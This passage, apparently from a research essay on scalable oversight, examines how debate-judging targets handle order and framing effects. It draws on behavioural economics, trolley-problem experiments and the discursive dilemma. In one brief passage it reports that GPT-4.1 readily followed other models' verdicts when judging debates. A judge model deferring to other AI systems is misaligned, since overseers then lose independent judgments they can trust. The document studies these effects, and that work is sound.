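Even a zero order gap is then weak evidence of what residents prefer. Suppose 60% choose the ban in each order, but only 20% always back it, while 40% choose whichever side comes first and 40% choose whichever comes second. If everyone swayed by the order would rather keep cars, 80% of residents oppose the ban, although 60% vote for it in either order.

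Researchers can look for evidence against the assumption that a frame never pushes people in opposite directions by checking whether its effect reverses in any subgroup. In the pension data, participation was higher under automatic enrolment in every group that Goldin and Reck could observe. For debate, researchers could compare the effect of order across age groups or types of question. A panel of judge models would often fail this test, since some models favour the first position and others the second.

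With more than two options, aggregate choices allow another check. Cheung and Masatlioglu study labels such as "recommended", which in their model can only make an option more attractive. In their example, 70% choose A when nothing is labeled, 45% when only B or only C is labeled, and 10% when both are. Their model rules out this pattern, even though each added label lowers A's share. Each label alone draws away 25% of people, so the two together can draw away at most 50%, which would leave at least 20% choosing A.

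### When the consistent can stand in for the rest

The calculation so far gives the preferences of people whose choices don't change with the frame. Extending the result to everyone requires another assumption, which Goldin and Reck call consistency independence. It means that whether the frame changes a person's choice is unrelated to what that person prefers.

In the pension data, 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of those preferred to take part. But both consistency and preference for the pension rose with pay. Other things being equal, employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 40 points more likely to prefer the pension.

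Goldin and Reck therefore tried several ways of estimating what the inconsistent employees wanted:

| Assumption about inconsistent employees | Share of them preferring the pension | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| Same preferences as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because they have less at stake | 56% | 69% |

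All three estimates give the pension a majority, but the car ban might not have one. If residents follow the order because they are tired or reading quickly, the consistent residents may be a fair sample of everyone. If they follow it because the issue matters little to them, the two groups may want different things. Delivery drivers and parents of asthmatic children will probably have firm views, while people who visit the centre twice a year may not. Total support for the ban is 64% if 80% of the residents who follow the order mildly prefer it, but 46% if only 20% of them do.

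Goldin and Reck suggest learning about the undecided by changing how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want. They call a feature that does this, such as time pressure, a decision quality instrument. Suppose researchers give some randomly chosen residents more time, and the ban's win rates change from 70% and 40% to 60% and 45%. The share of consistent residents rises from 70% to 85%. Of the newly consistent 15%, a third back the ban and the rest oppose it. If the remaining 15% split the same way, the ban's overall support is 50%, even though most of the originally consistent residents wanted it.

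This works only if the extra time leaves preferences unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for a choice between familiar products. In a debate, more time to think about Bob's argument may change what a resident wants, and the method can't distinguish this from a resident getting better at expressing an existing preference.

### Asking people which choice they stand by

A more direct method is to show people their conflicting choices and let them decide what to do. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried this with 596 Cornell students, 237 of whom returned for another session two to four weeks later. The students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers presented the same investments in seven ways, for example as a two-stage gamble or as a single gamble with the same overall odds. Of the returning students, 26% initially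 chose differently between those two versions.

The researchers then put pairs of earlier choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both. Students could change either choice, swap them, or leave both as they were. The researchers also asked the question about pairs in which the choices already matched, to check whether the question alone made people change their answers.

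Among the returning students, 46.0% of inconsistent choices led to a revision, compared with 1.9% of consistent ones. Across all comparisons, the share of possible inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% by the end of the second session. The researchers found no systematic change in the average willingness to take risks, though their estimates were imprecise.

One effect did not shrink when students reconsidered their choices. They still often chose differently when the screen also showed, in grey, other events that could have happened but hadn't. Benjamin and colleagues therefore don't classify this difference as a mistake.

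Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. Participants could let a rule choose for them, and that choice could determine their payment. They accepted six standard rules about 85% of the time. They accepted the opposite rules, such as choosing C over A in the same situation, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to everything.

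The participants then chose between lotteries and often broke the rules they had accepted. People who wanted a rule broke it about as often as people who didn't. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out a conflict, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

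Both experiments suggest that many inconsistent choices are mistakes by people's own standards. But the mathematical structure of a lottery makes it easier to see that two versions of a choice are equivalent than it is when people weigh cleaner air against longer journeys.

### What this would look like for a debate judge

A resident could judge the car debate under the "ban" wording, then several other debates, and then the car debate again under the "allow" wording. If the two verdicts favoured different outcomes, the resident would see both and be asked whether the difference made sense. They could keep both verdicts, change either one, swap them or say that they had no settled view. Some residents whose verdicts agreed would get the same question, as at Cornell.

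Testing display order this way is harder because people remember the speeches. Waiting a few weeks would only partly solve this, and some residents would not return. Cornell paid its students $40.25 per session, so the method is probably too expensive to use on every training debate. Researchers could use it on a sample to check whether a cheaper target matches the verdicts people stand by.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's version would first ask residents whether they want their verdict to be the same whichever side they read first. Most would probably say yes, but that wouldn't settle which of two conflicting verdicts to keep. If the rule used the first verdict for both orders, the reading order would again decide the result.

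The wording of the second question could also matter most when people choose between the two verdicts. A resident might keep a verdict because it is at the top of the screen or labelled "your original answer". Calling the verdicts "inconsistent" rather than "different" implies that one has to change. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes existing methods of this kind as involving some "education" or "preaching". The comparison with already consistent choices shows that people don't revise just because someone asks, but it doesn't show whether the layout influenced which verdict they kept. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* investigates the related question of whether showing more clearly how lotteries' outcomes are related affects which choices people regard as mistakes.

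In the car debate, 30% of residents follow the order. If researchers could show each of them both verdicts and randomise which is listed first, they could measure the effect of the layout. Suppose 60% of this group settle on the ban when the verdict for it is listed first, and 40% when it is listed second. By Goldin and Reck's reasoning, 40% would choose the ban in either layout, 40% would reject it in either layout and 20% follow the layout. Adding this group to the residents who were consistent from the start gives 52% for the ban, 42% against it and 6% still undecided. The ban now has a majority whatever the last 6% want, whereas before the second question its support could have been anywhere from 40% to 70%. The second question is another choice in another frame, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, but it can still help if its layout sways far fewer people than the order did in the first.

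The same procedure is easy to run with a judge model, but the model may be more easily swayed than a person. GPT-4.1 readily followed other models' verdicts in the debates about blame, so it might also follow whichever of its own verdicts the prompt emphasised. Researchers would need to vary the layout for each judge model and also show it some consistent pairs.

Some residents will keep both verdicts after seeing them together. They may not have thought carefully about the conflict, or they may believe the difference matters. For example, a resident might oppose the ban when it is a new proposal but support it when it is already the city's plan, because people have made arrangements around it. If many residents give this reason, Frame Separability fails for the default. Researchers should then treat the existing plan as part of the question instead of averaging over it as if it were only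 another way of asking.

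## Whether the target matches what a judge would endorse on reflection

Removing the effect of order from a verdict improves it only if order was making it worse. Whether order did so for the car ban depends on what would make a verdict right. Irving and Askell's standard is the verdict someone would reach with full knowledge, no biases and unlimited time, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such standards work. Their arguments support four views of order effects. Order may be noise that hides a judgment the resident already has. Different orders may lead the resident to different conclusions on reflection, none more correct than the others. The question may have an answer only if every acceptable order leads to the same one. Or some orders may be better ways to think than others.

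### What reflection is meant to add

John Rawls gave reflective equilibrium its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from considered judgments, which they make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain, and looks for general principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one or the other until everything fits. Rawls asked whether this equilibrium is unique and left the question open.

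A related tradition defines what is good for a person as what they would want if they were fully informed. In "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009), Sobel traces it to John Stuart Mill, who proposed comparing two options by asking people fully acquainted with both. Sobel was answering David Enoch, who had challenged the whole tradition in "Why Idealize?" (2005).

Enoch compares relying on informed desires to charging a watch before checking the time. Charging the watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to charge it. Enoch thinks that, similarly, someone who believes people's desires make things good for them has no reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones, unless they assume an independent truth for the informed desires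 to track.

The same argument applies to order. If the car ban is right or wrong regardless of what anyone decides, a verdict that stays the same when the order changes may be better evidence of which it is, just as a charged watch is better evidence of the time. But if residents' verdicts make the ban right, it isn't obvious why the verdicts that stay the same should count more than the others.

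Sobel replies that information lets people understand what each option would be like. He compares this with finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would clean the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order, so that leftover toothpaste doesn't spoil the first flavour. The tester can do this without believing in a correct favourite that exists apart from the taster's likes.

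Sobel writes about what is good for one person, but his reply suggests a test for debates. Suppose residents who read Alice's speeches first end up believing that the ban would prevent 200 asthma admissions a year, while those who read Bob's first believe it would prevent 50. Order has changed what they understand, so Sobel's reasoning supports removing its effect. Now suppose both groups remember the same figure, but the first group cares more about it. The toothpaste comparison helps much less here, and anyone who wants to remove the effect needs another reason. Researchers could look for the difference with a short factual quiz. If the two groups' answers match but their verdicts still differ, order is probably affecting how residents weigh the facts.

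Enoch defended his argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already allowed one exception, for theories that openly revise the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. Someone designing a training target can use this exception because they are choosing a standard, not analysing what people already mean by "good", but they still have to defend their choice.

### If order is noise

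On the simplest view, a resident already has a considered judgment about cars, and the reading order only interferes with how they express it. Each verdict is then a measurement of that judgment, with some error, and averaging several verdicts should bring the result closer to it.

Suppose a resident gives their considered verdict 70% of the time in any one order, and their errors in different orders are independent. The majority verdict matches the considered one 84% of the time over five orders and 95% of the time over fifteen. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, with orders in place of jurors. The theorem also implies, as Irving and Askell note in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, that majority voting makes judgments worse if each one is more likely to be wrong than right.

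The swap-consistent target also does well on this view. Two orders give the same verdict 58% of the time, and 84% of those verdicts are correct. That equals the accuracy of using five orders with fewer than half as many judgments, but it leaves 42% of debates without a verdict.

The experiments in which people revised many of their conflicting lottery choices give this view some support. But averaging recovers the considered judgment only if the errors in different orders cancel. The errors should also shrink when people think harder. Experiments with professional philosophers bear on both points. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that almost all earlier experiments had used people without philosophical training, so defenders of philosophical method could reply that experts would do better.

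In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two versions of the trolley problem. In the Switch case, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a side-track, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. (Some participants saw a version with a trapdoor instead of a push.)

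Participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. According to *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), this difference fits a general pattern in which order affects only judgments of actions that people normally accept, and only right after a case in which they reject the proposed action.

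The two Switch ratings average 3.7, slightly on the good side of neutral. This matches what people would think on reflection only if that judgment happens to fall halfway between the two ratings. If seeing Push first distorts people's judgment of Switch, the average is half a point too harsh. If it instead helps them notice that flipping the switch also kills someone, 4.2 may be closer to their judgment on reflection, which would make the average too lenient. The ratings don't show which effect seeing Push first has.

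Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides, other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The median time on the first trolley case doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds. The order effect did not shrink for philosophers or for anyone else, although the study was large enough to detect fairly small differences.

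Expertise didn't reduce the order effect either. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that order affected them less.

Framing effects were larger still. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when they described how many would be saved. Reflection and familiarity with the problem made no detectable difference.

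These results count against the idea that a minute or two of extra thought brings people back to a stable judgment. They are much weaker evidence about Rawls's equilibrium, which might take years to reach. They also concern the order of questions, not the order of speeches in a debate, and nobody showed the participants how they would have answered in the other order. When a reader of his blog suggested telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them reconsider, Schwitzgebel thought this might reduce the effect, or might strengthen it by making people want to stay consistent with their first answer. He added that even stable answers could be wrong.

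### If reflection can end in different places

Reflection may also build on whichever consideration came first. A resident who first considers asthma may adopt the principle that children's health outranks convenience, and then judge Bob's delivery times by that principle. Another who first considers a neighbour's wheelchair may decide that nobody should lose access to the centre, and treat the asthma figures as a reason for cleaner buses. Each could keep adjusting principles and judgments until they are consistent, and the two residents could still reach different equilibria.

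Something like this seemed to happen to philosophers in the 2012 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman. After every participant had read all the cases, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The doctrine would justify treating Push as worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases to shift answers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%.

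If order affected only how philosophers expressed fixed principles, the principles themselves should not have changed. Schwitzgebel suggests that some philosophers instead reached their verdicts under the influence of order and then chose a principle to match. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate the effect in their 2015 study. Among philosophers who saw Switch first, 59% supported the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. Only 66 of those philosophers were tested under conditions close to the original and did not know the earlier research, which is too few for a fair comparison. The 2012 result is therefore suggestive at best.

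The same thing could happen more slowly to a whole discipline. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Mike Otsuka quoted a suggestion he made in 2008 about trolley cases in which the side track loops back towards the five. Most moral philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley in these cases. Otsuka wondered whether they think so because they first met the looping track alongside the ordinary switch case. He had taught a class a case like Push and then a looping version of it, and most students who gave an opinion thought the killing impermissible in both. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had looked briefly at whether the order of cases in published papers predicted the papers' conclusions, and saw no strong relationship.

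Critics of full-information accounts argue that more information won't remove this dependence. According to Norlin's (1995) review of an article by Connie Rosati, such accounts appeal to what a person's fully informed self, or "Ideal Advisor", would have them pursue. Rosati doubts that a single advisor could appreciate every possible life, because having lived one way changes how a person experiences another. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also called the approach unworkable, though he later defended the reasons for wanting informed desires. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they represent them. A table of hospital admissions and a film of a child struggling to breathe may both be accurate, and telling the resident to take in all the facts doesn't settle which to use. The problem therefore applies to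 framing as well as order.

If this view is right, the order-averaged target can describe a position that nobody would reach. If half of all orders lead a resident to firmly support the ban and half lead to firm opposition, the target is 0.5, which is the correct share of orders leading to support but doesn't match the resident's view under any order. The swap-consistent target avoids this false compromise when two orders disagree, but it also omits that each order produced a firm view.

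### Three coherent positions and one contradiction

The problem gets worse when several questions depend on each other. Let p be the claim that cleaner air is worth longer journeys, and let q be the claim that it is fair to make people who can't walk far bear part of the cost. Suppose a resident thinks the ban is right exactly when both claims are true. Three orders of argument lead the resident to these positions:

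| Order of arguments | Cleaner air is worth it (p) | The burden is fair (q) | The ban is right (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each order produces a coherent set of beliefs, but the majority verdicts contradict each other. A model trained to give them would tell the council that cleaner air is worth the longer journeys, that the burden is fair, and that the ban is wrong, even though the first two claims are enough to justify it. Sampling more from the three orders would not fix this.

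The average probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are consistent, as any average of coherent positions is. The contradiction appears only when each average is turned into a yes or no, which training can do without anyone intending it. If a debater chooses which answer to defend and its reward is the average win rate, it does best by always defending the answer that wins in two orders out of three. A judge model that learns to report the averages avoids the problem, though it can return if someone asks the model for a decision.

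Raising the bar for a "yes" also helps. If p and q each hold in more than two-thirds of the orders, both hold together in more than one-third, so the claim that they are not both true can't pass the same bar. With k premises, the bar has to be k/(k + 1). A ban that depended on ten separate claims would need a bar of about 91%, close to requiring every order to agree.

With only two orders, a strict majority requires the same verdict in both, so the majority verdicts can't conflict. With four presentations, they can conflict when a case rests on three premises. If each premise fails in a different presentation, each holds in three of the four, but all three hold together in only one.

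Lawyers call this pattern the doctrinal paradox, and its general form is the discursive dilemma. In the standard example, three judges each hold consistent views, but a majority accepts each of the two premises needed for a conclusion and a different majority rejects the conclusion. In the car example, the orders take the place of the judges.

List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, modeled how people decide such linked questions one at a time. A person starts with an inclination to accept or reject each statement. They consider the statements in some order and follow their inclinations, except that they must accept whatever their earlier decisions imply.

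In the 2002 working paper of the same title, List gives the example of someone inclined to accept all of the following:

- Young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school.
- If so, compulsory national service isn't justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces youth crime.
- If so, compulsory national service is justifiable.
- Compulsory national service is justifiable.

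Someone who takes the two statements about freedom first rejects national service, but accepts it if they take the two about crime first. They hear no new arguments and reason validly both times.

List proved that two orders can lead a person to opposite conclusions about a statement if, and only if, the person's initial inclinations are inconsistent with respect to it. Within the model, then, such a reversal shows that the person has an unresolved conflict, and averaging over orders doesn't resolve it. Of the 120 possible orders of the five statements, 92 end with national service justified and 28 with it unjustified, but that 77% doesn't measure how strongly the person favours national service. If the statement that it is justifiable always comes last, the orders of the other four split evenly, 12 to 12. The difference arises because the conclusion is itself one of the five statements,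 and when it comes early, the person judges it by initial inclination.

List also proved a result about groups that must settle every statement by applying the same rule to each and counting all members equally. For some combinations of consistent members, the outcome depends on which statement the group takes first. This applies to averaging if each reading order is treated as a member. If the council in the car example starts with p and q, the majority accepts both, and the ban follows. If it starts with the ban, the majority rejects it, and the council must then give up p or q. Averaging has removed the order of the arguments, but the result now depends on the order of the questions. List points out that whoever sets that order can steer the outcome.

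### If a question is settled only where all acceptable paths agree

One response is to make a weaker claim. Perhaps the car ban is right for a resident only if every acceptable course of reflection would lead them to support it. If some would lead them to support it and others to oppose it, the question would have no settled answer for that resident.

Michael Smith defended a demanding version of this idea in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. He also argued that talk of such reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would converge, so without convergence there would be no such reasons. Smith's condition covers everyone, so the car ban fails it if parents of asthmatic children and delivery drivers would still disagree after ideal reflection. A condition that covers only the different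 paths open to one resident is easier to meet.

This view favours the swap-consistent target and handles the contradiction well, because whatever several coherent positions have in common is itself coherent. In the car example, the three orders agree on none of the three questions, so the target gives no verdict on any of them. The orders do agree that at least one of p and q is true. The view also allows a verdict on one question despite much disagreement on others. Almost any course of reflection would lead residents to reject a plan that made the air dirtier and journeys longer, and that verdict can stand even if the question of the car ban stays open.

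It also gives invariance a different role. On the noise view, invariance is only evidence that a verdict is correct, so an invariant verdict may still be wrong, and a flip is a reason to keep looking, perhaps with a better judge or a new traffic study. Here, agreement across all acceptable paths is what makes a verdict correct, so no error can remain once every path agrees. A flip between two acceptable paths then shows that there is nothing further to find, and a model should learn to call the question open.

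But two readings of one transcript are a very small sample of those paths. Suppose 90% of acceptable paths lead to the ban and 10% lead away from it, so the question is unsettled. Two paths chosen at random would still lead to the same verdict 82% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of paths lead to a different verdict, a researcher would need 29 paths in a row with the same verdict, and no finite number would prove that all paths lead to it.

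Reading the speeches in either order may not be an acceptable way to reach a verdict. A judge who always picks the longer speech gives the same verdict in both orders, but would presumably drop the habit if someone pointed it out. Reflection can also change verdicts without making them less dependent on order. In the 2015 philosophers' study, 54% of participants without special instructions rated the paired trolley cases the same, compared with 39% of those told to reflect, but the order effect was no smaller in the group told to reflect. More thought may therefore change a verdict that is the same in both orders, or settle one that depends on the order.

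Choosing the acceptable paths raises the same difficulty as choosing the admissible frames. Excluding misunderstandings, as Bernheim and Rangel suggest, still leaves many paths. The resident's current standards could narrow the choice, but they may conflict. If the resident's later standards are used instead, the resident will tend to approve of whichever path they took. Someone who becomes a keen cyclist after a year without a car will probably say that the year helped them see the issue more clearly, and so will someone who spent it driving an elderly parent to appointments. A stricter test would accept a path only if people who reached the opposite view also consider it a fair way to decide. As with wordings that both sides must approve, very few paths might pass.

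### If some orders are better than others

Thinking well often depends on considering things in a particular order, which people choose on purpose, but the views so far treat all acceptable orders alike. Many courts keep a defendant's past convictions from the jury until after the verdict, because jurors who hear about them first may read the rest of the evidence differently. Wine tasters usually try light wines before heavy ones for a similar reason. Nobody proposes to average the verdicts of juries that heard about the convictions before the other evidence with those of juries that heard about them after it. Sobel's ice-cream tester, by contrast, varied the order because no order was known to be better.

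A resident judging the car ban might want to hear from a child's mother only after learning how many asthma admissions the ban would prevent. Rawls's conditions also favour that order, since he set aside judgments that people make when upset or frightened. Suppose 45% of residents back the ban when they read the facts first, and 65% do when they read the emotional appeals first. The order-averaged target is 55%. If the verdicts under the two orders are independent, a target that keeps only verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped is 60%. Both targets favour the ban, although it loses under the order that residents might choose.

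The averaging formula can accommodate this view by giving the better order all the weight, but the swap-consistent target can't, because a conflicting verdict in the worse order blocks the verdict in the better one.

It is less clear which order is better. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that people may judge calm, factual debates more accurately than emotional ones, but add that the reverse could be true. A statistic is easy to pass over, and the mother's account may make a resident take it seriously. The trolley results leave the same doubt. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assumed that order was irrelevant to their cases, but they concede that some people may have been responding to it rationally. Seeing Push first might either confuse people about Switch or teach them something about it.

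Judges can't settle this by endorsing an order afterwards, since a resident won over by the emotional appeals may praise the order that put the appeals first. To check for this, researchers could randomly assign residents to read the facts or the appeals first, then ask which order they would recommend to someone new to the question. If both groups recommend the facts first, that is reasonable evidence that people endorse that order, but if each group recommends the order it read, the endorsement is itself an order effect. Asking a separate group before they see any debate would also help, because they couldn't yet tell which order helps which side.

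Letting judges hear the facts first is compatible with averaging over which side speaks first. The detective-story debates separated facts, accusations and rebuttals into stages. A debate about cars could likewise put facts in the first stage and appeals in the last, and researchers could still swap the order of Alice and Bob within each stage. The stages would then follow the order judges endorse, and the averaging would cover only whether Alice or Bob speaks first, which most residents would probably accept deciding by coin toss.
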